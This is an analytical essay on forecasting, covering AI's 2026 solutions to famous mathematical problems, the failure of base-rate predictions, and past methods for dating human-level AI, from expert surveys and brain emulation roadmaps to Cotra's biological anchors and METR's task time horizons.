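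On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI*, a post from the same month by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which makes its success rate about 9%. At AI Impacts' hazard rate, about 24 of 4,000 conjectures would be solved in a year. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's performance, since the 372 include partial progress and most of the problems were presumably less famous than those on Wikipedia, but the 15-fold difference is large enough to allow for both.

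The Millennium problems show the same break. Six were open at the start of 2026. If each had a 1.3% chance of being solved in a given year, the rate in the Metaculus essay, and the problems were independent, the chance that two or more would be solved in one year was about 1 in 400.

The problems weren't independent, because AI sped up work on all of them. The historical base rate reflected the work of human mathematicians, few of whom were working on any particular problem at any time. AI systems could try thousands of problems in parallel, including many that no specialist had time for. The base rate summarized the old process fairly, but it couldn't be used to predict that the process would change. To allow for that change, a forecaster had to make a separate forecast about AI.

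An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that in January 2026 somebody gave AI a 10% chance of becoming good enough that year to have a 30% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis, and otherwise used the old rate:

10% × 30% + 90% × 0.6% ≈ 3.5%

The result is six times the base rate, and nearly all of it comes from two guesses about AI. Snodin's estimate for nanotechnology has the same structure.

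### Who expected it

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were poor up to the last week before the proof was announced. In 2021 the two methods in the Metaculus essay gave median dates of 2056 and 2073, and the site's forecasters said 2067. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the site's estimate was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and stood at 2035 just before the announcement. Many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, it adds, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still far from 2026. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) notes that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof.

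Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast by Claude, which put the probability of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. AI Impacts' hazard rate gives 0.06% for 40 days. Claude's forecast would therefore have been about right if nothing had changed since the twentieth century.

People who were asked about AI, rather than about one problem, did better.

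| Forecast made | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI solves an important conjecture before 2030 | 71% |
| November 2025 | AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% |
| December 2025 | AI solves one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027 | 13% |
| February 2026 | Somebody proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | About 25% |
| April 2026 | AI solves one of the 129 before 2027 | 29% |
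| June 2026 | AI solves a Millennium problem independently, with publication in a journal | Median December 2035 |

Most of these forecasts come from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. The earliest is *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?*. In Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, the chance for 2026 was 13% in December and more than doubled over the next four months. The February figure of 25%, from *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, is the most impressive, since most of it was for a collaboration between people and AI. But only 16 people had traded in that market, so it may have been luck.

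The other two are from Metaculus. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) dates from well before AI could do such work. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) had only 17 forecasters, and its requirement of a journal publication pushes the date back.

A fair number of people foresaw that AI would solve hard problems, but few foresaw how fast. Years earlier, the mathematician Timothy Gowers had written that computers would completely revolutionise research in pure mathematics "during the next century" (quoted in The Decoder). He seems to have been right, but his prediction allowed a range of a hundred years.

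By the spring of 2026, some evidence supported a much shorter range, but it was hard to interpret. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) quotes Tao describing AI's results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Nobody outside the laboratories could tell whether AI was solving a larger share of the problems it tried or the laboratories were simply trying more problems.

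A more direct clue came in August, when Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but improved a bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic said it didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* went further and said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week before.

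This judgement about the techniques may well have been correct, but it was a badly misleading guide to the date, because the model's ability to produce a major result as a by-product of a failed attempt was better evidence about the date than the result itself. It was also reasonable to expect that somebody would soon repeat the attempt with a stronger model.

### Did a programme give better dates?

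The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, this problem had a programme of computer-assisted work, which several groups were pursuing. They looked for blow-up in simpler equations first, used a computer to find an approximate solution, and then tried to prove that an exact one lay close to it. If that worked, they moved on to harder equations. This was a partial roadmap with good milestones, though nobody knew whether the method would work for the last step, in which friction counteracts the blow-up. In 2025 some of the researchers expected a solution within years rather than decades.

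Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked on the problem with Alpöge and several AI models. They progressed slowly for most of a year, reaching blow-up in an equation for flow through porous material. On 15 August 2026 they obtained it for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, with a smooth outside force. Buckmaster recalls in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026) that they released this result on 7 September, the night before OpenAI announced blow-up for Navier–Stokes, also with an outside force. On 20 November, the day of the Riemann proof, he and Alpöge announced a stronger solution that needs no force.

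How far OpenAI relied on the programme is disputed. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that the company started working on the proof after learning of the method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denies this.

The predicted dates for Navier–Stokes were more accurate, off by a few years at most, while those for Riemann were off by decades or, in the last week, by nine years. I doubt the programme explains all of this difference. The people who gave short dates were working with AI and expected it to help, so they may have been right about AI rather than about the remaining steps. Outsiders who knew of the programme were more cautious. In June 2026 Live Science still described AI as some distance from solving the general problem.

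The programme's milestones were more useful than its dates. Anybody who learned in late August that the Euler problem had been solved could have guessed that Navier–Stokes might follow within months. The research programmes for the Riemann hypothesis had no such milestone. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey published in February, has a section on the remaining steps of one approach, but the proof took a different one. It extends an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which are simpler analogues of the ordinary numbers. Knowing the remaining steps of one approach put no upper limit on the wait, and no lower limit either, because another approach could be shorter.

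One of OpenAI's October manuscripts, on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, was something like a milestone for a few weeks. In Mowshowitz's summary of Alpöge's timeline, the work that led to the proof starts with another result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, less than six weeks later. Tao suggested 2050 at about the start of that period. The missing piece was already public, or nearly so, but even experts had no way to tell how important it was, just as Fermi's group had split uranium without noticing.

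### The problems that remain

Four Millennium problems were still open in late November 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet Yam News. One is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The others are the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the mass gap half of the Yang–Mills problem.

A forecaster could apply the pooled rule of succession to these problems, counting each month a problem stays open as one trial. The table shows the rule's results at the start of December 2026 for three starting dates.

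| Counting from | Solved | Problem-months | Half-life of each remaining problem | Chance that a given one falls by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | 3 | About 2,030 | 29 years | 3% |
| January 2026 | 2 | 63 | 15 months | 46% |
| July 2026 | 2 | 27 | 6 months | 76% |

The first row averages over a quarter of a century in which AI could contribute almost nothing. The last two rows are based on two events and start just before a cluster of successes, which makes the rate look higher than it is. They also don't account for differences in difficulty, and the two problems that were solved were probably the easiest for AI. On the other hand, they don't account for further improvement in AI.

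Bettors seem to have moved from the first row to the second. Mowshowitz reports that within a week of the Riemann proof, a real-money market's estimate of the chance that P versus NP would be solved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. He called the jump an overreaction, mainly because the old price had been too low, and thought the market's 16% chance of a verified solution by the end of 2026 was too high. The Riemann proof is some evidence about P versus NP, since the same kind of system will attempt both, but hardly enough to multiply the odds by twenty.

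Forecasters could better estimate a problem's difficulty by counting serious attempts instead of years. Ten thousand failed attempts by AI agents in a month are much stronger evidence of difficulty than a year in which nobody seriously tries. OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 attempts is valuable because it includes the failures that Tao said were going unreported. If laboratories published the same figure for the remaining Millennium problems, along with the model and the amount of computing used, forecasters could see whether each new model was getting further. Partial results help too, and OpenAI has published some on the Hodge and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures. Without such records, the mathematician Auffinger (2026) had good reason to write in September, in *Open problems, open mathematics*, that none of his colleagues could predict where they would be in two years, or even three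 months.

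## Human-level AI: estimates made before 2023

People who tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive before 2023 had no list of steps for building it. They also didn't agree on what would count as success, whereas a famous mathematical problem has an exact statement. AI has since changed too much for their forecasts to serve as current estimates, but they still show how people predict the arrival of a machine that nobody knows how to build. Most forecasters simply gave their judgement. A few drew up a detailed roadmap for a different route, copying a human brain into a computer. The most influential forecast was based on an estimate of the computing power needed instead of a roadmap.

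### Bare judgement

The field's founders gave the first dates. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had postponed his estimate by 16 years, to 1994, give or take ten years.

Muehlhauser (2016) read many of these forecasts in context for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. He found overconfidence between 1956 and 1973, but also a good deal of exaggeration by later writers. The best-known example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained at least one factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

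John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, gave a more careful answer in 1977. He said the work needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, "and you want the Einsteins first". This is close to Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between insight and grind. McCarthy thought the work would take between five and 500 years, a range about as wide as his uncertainty warranted.

Armstrong and Sotala had the largest collection of forecasts of human-level AI. Two researchers had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which estimated when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each estimate to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave probabilities.

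The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had clustered in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no visible difference. They also found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of their own life expectancy.

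Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column for how each forecaster reached a date, where one possible entry was "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Both groups included Good and Ray Kurzweil. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, but argued that the case against expert timelines still held because the experts disagreed with one another, many of their dates had already passed, and the psychological research on expertise was unaffected.

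Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they did for a living, and the groups no longer looked alike.

| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These differences don't show that any group was better at forecasting. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so the first row may reflect who joined the field rather than what they learned there.

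The forecasts are also far from 95 independent opinions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks because, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out, it doesn't compare old forecasts with new ones. A forecast made in 1970 for 2050 can't have failed yet, so looking only at failures leaves out the cautious forecasts.

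AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions, after researchers removed duplicates and survey results. Forecasters before and after 2000 expected similar waits for human-level AI. Only the six earliest predictions, made before 1980, were different. All six forecast a wait shorter than the typical 30 years, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶).

As with nanotechnology, a wait that doesn't shrink over the decades is a bad sign. In a companion report on AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) noted that the typical predicted date had moved about one year later each year. He suggested this was because people with no idea when something will arrive choose a date between 10 and 50 years away. Less than 10 years seems too soon when nobody knows how to build it, and more than 50 seems overconfident unless one can name a specific obstacle. If he is right, many of these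 dates were chosen because they sounded reasonable, and they contained little information about AI.

### Asking everyone the same question

People who publish a forecast tend to have something exciting to say. Surveys reduce this bias, and AI Impacts found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later than similar people did in public statements.

| Survey | Who answered | Human-level AI |
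|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20–50 years, 42% said more than 50 |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Even chance by 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 29 of the 100 most cited living AI scientists | 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2070 |
| 2022 | Researchers published at leading AI conferences | Even chance by about 2060 |

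The rows aren't strictly comparable because the questions differed. In the 2012–13 survey, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The 2022 survey question was about a harder goal, machines that outperform people at every task.

MIRI's 2013 essay *When Will AI Be Created?* credits the 1972 group with doing "pretty well" because their most common answer was more than 50 years. This is generous, since the 42% who gave that answer were right, but the other 58% or so had expected human-level AI by 2022. The answer was also broad, covering both 60 years and a thousand. In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that a few thousand years seemed reasonable to him, while Yudkowsky expected one to ten decades.

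The averages in the table also don't show how much the experts disagreed. In the 2012–13 survey, the median year given for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, but the mean was 2072 and the standard deviation was 110 years.

Computer chess allows a proper test of expert judgement because the predicted event has happened. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, 43 participants guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. One chose the right year, 1997. Thirteen guessed too early, 28 guessed too late, and one said never. Eleven of the late guesses were for 2010 or after. The participants built chess programs, and such programs had been improving steadily for two decades. Forecasters who simply extended that trend got almost exactly the right year.

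The chess trend worked because chess ratings apply to both people and machines, so the threshold was a specific rating. General intelligence had no such scale. The MIRI essay recommends looking for a measure that rises predictably and on which some known score would guarantee human-level AI, but adds that nobody had found one.

Muehlhauser concluded in 2016 that only very wide ranges were appropriate, and his 70% range was about 10 to 120 years. The range was honest, and human-level AI has not arrived before its early end, since AI still can't do the manual jobs in his definition. But the range is too wide to help a government decide whether to prepare now or leave the problem to later generations.

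The typical predicted date in Armstrong and Sotala's database was 2030, which looks much better in December 2026 than it did in 2012. That may be luck, because if people always say "about twenty years", some will eventually be right without having reasoned any better than those who said it in 1960.

### Copying the brain

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom took a different approach in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). They asked how engineers could copy a particular human brain into a computer without first understanding intelligence. If the copy were accurate enough, it would think as the original did, just as a photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its owner can't read. They divided the work into three steps:

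1. Scan. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope.
2. Interpret. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where neurons connect, and estimates from their appearance how each one behaves.
3. Simulate. A computer runs the resulting equations, together with a simulated body and surroundings.

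"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power to simulate a human brain. If it is enough to model when each neuron fires, the simulation would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which the paper expected by 2019. Modelling the electrical activity inside each neuron would take 10²² and delay the date to 2033. Adding the cell's chemistry would take 10²⁵ and delay it to 2044. Even the first date was optimistic. The first computer to reach 10¹⁸ on the standard test, in 2022, cost about $600 million, although a brain simulation might not need such precise arithmetic.

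Armstrong and Sotala accepted Sandberg and Bostrom's plan for brain emulation as "grind", meaning that it mainly required sustained work rather than new insights. They also liked that it came with testable predictions along the way. Its milestones included a complete emulation of a very simple animal before anyone attempted an insect, a mouse or a person.

The obvious animal is *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete map of its neural wiring in 1986, so most of the scanning was finished 22 years before the roadmap. The simulation is also easy. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so even at the more demanding electrical level the worm needs only

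10²² ÷ 10¹¹ × 302 ≈ 3 × 10¹³ operations a second

A single modern graphics card can do that. If whole brain emulation were pure grind, the worm should have been close.

In 2011, Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, expected a worm emulation by around 2021. His test was to teach a worm something, upload it, and check that the simulated worm still had the learned behaviour. David Dalrymple, who was working on the problem, wrote at about the same time that he would be extremely surprised if it were still open in 2020. The problem was still open then, and as of December 2026 nobody is publicly known to have passed Kaufman's test.

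### The step that hid an insight

The worm's wiring had been mapped and computers were fast enough, so the obstacle had to be the middle step, interpretation. A picture of a synapse shows that two neurons connect, but it doesn't reliably show how strong the connection is, whether it excites or inhibits the second neuron, or how the response changes with experience. Sandberg and Bostrom knew that researchers would have to estimate these values, and they hoped that further study would reveal how to do so from a sufficiently detailed scan.

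In 2023 Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton measured how serious the problem was by activating the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recording how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from the predictions of models built on the wiring diagram, partly because some neurons release chemicals that reach other neurons without passing through a synapse, and the diagram doesn't include those routes.

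Experiments on living worms might eventually fill in the missing values through routine measurement. But nobody can stimulate 10¹¹ neurons one by one in a living person, so the human version depends on working out a neuron's behaviour from preserved tissue. Nobody knew how to do that even for a worm. The plan, which seemed to need only better microscopes and faster computers, therefore also needed a new insight.

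According to the MIRI essay, brain emulation may be largely an engineering problem, but it would need much progress in neuroscience and is especially hard to forecast without a working example in a simple animal. Sandberg and Bostrom's three dates for when there would be enough computing power span 25 years because nobody knew how much detail an emulation must include.

Kaufman later said that he expected human emulation to be at least 58 years away. One reply was that small, poorly funded teams had done the work on worms, so their slow progress was weak evidence of what a serious programme could do. Somebody in 1930 could similarly have concluded that sequencing the human genome was hopeless because biologists had not yet sequenced any genes. Fusion researchers make the same defence, with the same merit and weakness.

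Scanning has meanwhile made excellent progress, as one would expect of work that mainly takes sustained effort. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A simple simulation that treated all neurons as nearly identical correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding, so wiring alone may reveal more about some circuits than one would expect from the worm. Other researchers used machine learning to fill in unknown values in the fly's visual system. In 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about half a billion synapses, after recording the activity of tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse was alive. A human brain is about a million times larger than that sample.

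None of this is a copy of an individual animal with its memories, but the roadmap let people test the plan on an animal for which the other steps were nearly complete. They found the weak step that way, decades before any date given for human emulation.

### Listing what is missing

Without a roadmap for AI itself, some forecasters listed the abilities that current systems lacked and guessed how long each would take to develop. Muehlhauser gave examples in 2016. A forecaster might say that human-level AI needs hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a way to combine logic with statistical learning, so it must be at least 20 years away. Or they might note that no single system could master all the games for the 1970s Atari console, and estimate that mastering all PlayStation 3 games would take at least another 15 years.

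He had never seen anyone use much more than intuition for the numbers, though he relied partly on such reasoning himself when he confidently ruled out human-level AI within ten years. The method assumes that engineers will have to supply each missing ability separately. In practice, several of them improved together as companies trained larger versions of the same kind of model. Because one step can supply several missing abilities, a forecaster who adds them up can count the same work several times.

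### Computing power as a substitute

Other forecasters looked at computing power rather than abilities. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation a human brain does, extended the trend in computer hardware, and predicted human-level AI for about 2010. By 2015, people could rent as much computing power as Moravec had estimated the brain uses for about $3 an hour, but they still didn't know what program to run on it.

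Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, is a much more careful version of the idea. By then, training large neural networks on large amounts of data was a method that seemed to improve reliably with scale. Cotra asked when somebody could afford enough computation to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. Her calculation, to which Epoch AI has published a guide, has four parts.

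The first is the amount of computation that training would take with 2020 algorithms. Cotra didn't know the amount, so she made several guesses based on the brain, her "biological anchors", and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
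| Neural network, short horizon | The model runs like a brain and gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training must repeat all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

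She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all of these were far too low. For comparison, OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, with about 10²³ operations.

The "horizon" in the table is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For the neural network anchors, the calculation is roughly:

training computation = computation per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

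A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once. For a model learning to run a company, feedback on a decision might take months, and each training example would take far more computation. Cotra considered the length of this delay, or horizon, her largest source of uncertainty.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. She intended these assumptions to give a very high figure that would probably be enough, despite their apparent precision.

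The other three parts determine when somebody can pay for the training. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years and to level off after a millionfold fall. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. After 2025, the resources that matter would therefore grow each year by a factor of about:

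algorithms 1.3 × price 1.3 × spending 1.4 ≈ 2.5

Cotra's combined estimate was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

She thought her model gave somewhat too much probability to early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too little to late ones, because by then researchers would probably have found other routes. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She did so because AI had progressed surprisingly fast, she had become more open to training with short horizons, and she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative. Her median moved by about ten years in two years, which suggests that the original spread was too narrow, though part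 of the change came from the new definition.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021, Yudkowsky replied to Cotra's original estimate in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He begins with an imaginary 1988 conversation between himself and Moravec, and argues that Cotra repeated Moravec's mistake.

The amount of computation a task needs depends on the method used. AI researchers will use a different method from the one evolution found for producing intelligence, so the amount of computation they will need can't be inferred from the amount the brain uses. The requirement also falls as researchers learn more. Computers therefore have no fixed amount to catch up with, and nobody can know the relevant amount before the method is known.

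He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, because if the methods of 2020 would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers had thirty years to invent better ones and would be trying hard to do so. He noted that the median of 2050 conveniently fitted an old joke that AI forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away.

Yudkowsky was reluctant to give his own dates, which makes his accuracy hard to judge. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that Yudkowsky had half-seriously accepted even odds on 2030.

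Cotra's defenders answered the comparison with Moravec well by pointing out that researchers in 2020 had a general method that worked better with more computation, which nobody had in 1988. Cotra also allowed for inefficiency, better algorithms and a very wide range of computing requirements, rather than assuming that AI would need exactly as much computation as the brain. She forecast roughly when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI, if training ever larger networks could produce it.

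Another reply was that the anchors were meant to set bounds, not pinpoint a year. On Cotra's assumptions, companies would have enough computation by 2060 for almost any training run one could reasonably imagine needing, so it would be mildly surprising if nobody had succeeded by then. This argument is sensible, but it can only support a claim that AI will probably arrive by some year. It doesn't rule out a method that needs less computation and arrives much sooner. Some defenders nonetheless used the anchors to argue that more than a 50% chance by 2036 was unreasonable.

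Critics of that upper limit pointed out that AI could arrive early in several ways. A model trained on short tasks might generalise to long ones, people might split long tasks into short ones, or somebody might find a method that needs less data. Defenders replied that one could have made a similar list in 1970 or 1990, and that GPT-3 had been out for more than a year without anyone getting it to do much that resembled a person's job. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public within about a year of that reply, in November 2022.

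### What the anchors got wrong

Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By then most forecasters expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so 2050 looked late. He drew on a review by John Crox, who had checked the assumptions behind Cotra's estimate, and behind a later model built on it, against measurements for 2020 to 2025.

Cotra had been roughly right about spending and the price of computation. Her large error was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they had improved by about 200%, so the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months rather than every two to three years. With the measured rates, Crox's version of the later model gave a date of 2030.

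Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation they needed had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise for a model that nobody has trained. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and image classification was by then an easy one.

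An invented example shows why this mattered so much. Suppose that the computation needed is 10 billion times what people can use today.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.5 | 26 |
| The same, but the requirement is ten times larger | 2.5 | 28 |
| The same as the first row, but algorithms improve threefold a year | 5.6 | 13 |

A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than three years, while the error in the rate halves the wait. Critics had mostly attacked the anchors, because comparing AI to half a billion years of evolution seemed silly. Soon after the report came out, the blogger Nostalgebraist was one of the few to notice that Cotra's figure for algorithms had very little evidence behind it. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, later added that Cotra had made the final spread too narrow by using single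 values for such rates instead of ranges.

Errors in the anchors matter when they are much larger than a factor of ten, and the anchors were 13 orders of magnitude apart. Alexander reports that the estimate barely changes with only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He wasn't sure whether this showed that the method worked or was good luck. One critic argued that it was no defence of the method, because an economist who averaged a forecast of the Second Coming with one of a visit by helpful aliens might also arrive at a normal growth rate, and nobody would trust the economist more for it.

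Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late but, so far, wrong about why. Yudkowsky had expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Instead, AI kept improving through larger training runs and more efficient versions of the same general approach, and researchers could still measure much of the progress in units of computation, as Cotra had assumed. The main exception was the discovery around 2024 that models do better when they use more computation on each answer. Some of Yudkowsky's supporters consider this the kind of change he meant, while Alexander considers it too small. They disagree partly about how different a method has to be to count as new.

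Yudkowsky's central claim, that nobody can know how much computing power human-level AI requires before knowing how to build it, was a decisive objection to Moravec. It was weaker against Cotra, because by 2020 researchers knew a method that would take them a long way. They couldn't have been sure of that at the time, though, and Cotra's report could not establish it. She had to assume scaling would continue to work, just as the chipmakers assumed that someone would find a way to print smaller lines.

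The forecast also had practical consequences. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky later wrote that Open Philanthropy and its allies had held badly founded timelines that controlled where funding went. If so, relying on the median did more harm than using the full distribution would have. Even in 2020, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI arriving before 2030 at about one in twelve, which is high for an event of that size.

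## Advanced AI: estimates made since 2023

The strongest public AI models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Such models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in 2026 AI solved several famous problems in mathematics. The models are less dependable at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both and four other models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

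Predicted dates for advanced AI have moved earlier as the models have improved. In the 2022 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. Almost 3,000 researchers answered a similar question a year later, and Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that the date had moved to 2047. The estimates can't have had a very firm basis if they shifted by about 13 years in one year.

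People who give dates for advanced AI may mean AGI, an AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be far better than people at almost everything. Many forecasters expect the automated researcher first, because it could speed up development of the other two.

Cotra had no direct measure of progress towards any of these in 2020, so she used computing power as a substitute. Since 2025, forecasters have had a curve that measures what AI systems can do.

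### The time horizon

The curve comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring a model by its 50% time horizon, which is the time humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

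chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. These horizons imply that b is about 0.8, so GPT-5 had roughly a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

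The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and the models usually work several times faster than people. It also averages very uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates found faster growth in recent years.

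| Estimate | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Whole record | 210 days |
| The same | 2024 | 185 days |
| The same | 2025 so far | 135 days |
| METR's original tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days |
| METR's larger set, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| The same | Since 2019 | 196 days |

The upper rows come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), and the lower rows come from METR (2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks. Adding tasks and removing flawed ones reduced the estimated recent doubling time by a fifth, without any change in the models.

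### From a horizon to a date

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster needs a current horizon, a threshold and a doubling time:

time left = log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon) × doubling time

The best models reached the top of METR's scale in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours that month and the threshold is a working year, about 2,000 hours:

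log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7 doublings

7 × 131 days ≈ 2.5 years

That gives November 2028. Other reasonable choices give these dates:

| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) | Ten working years (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | March 2027 | January 2028 | November 2028 |
| 131 days | July 2027 | November 2028 | January 2030 |
| 196 days | March 2028 | February 2030 | November 2031 |

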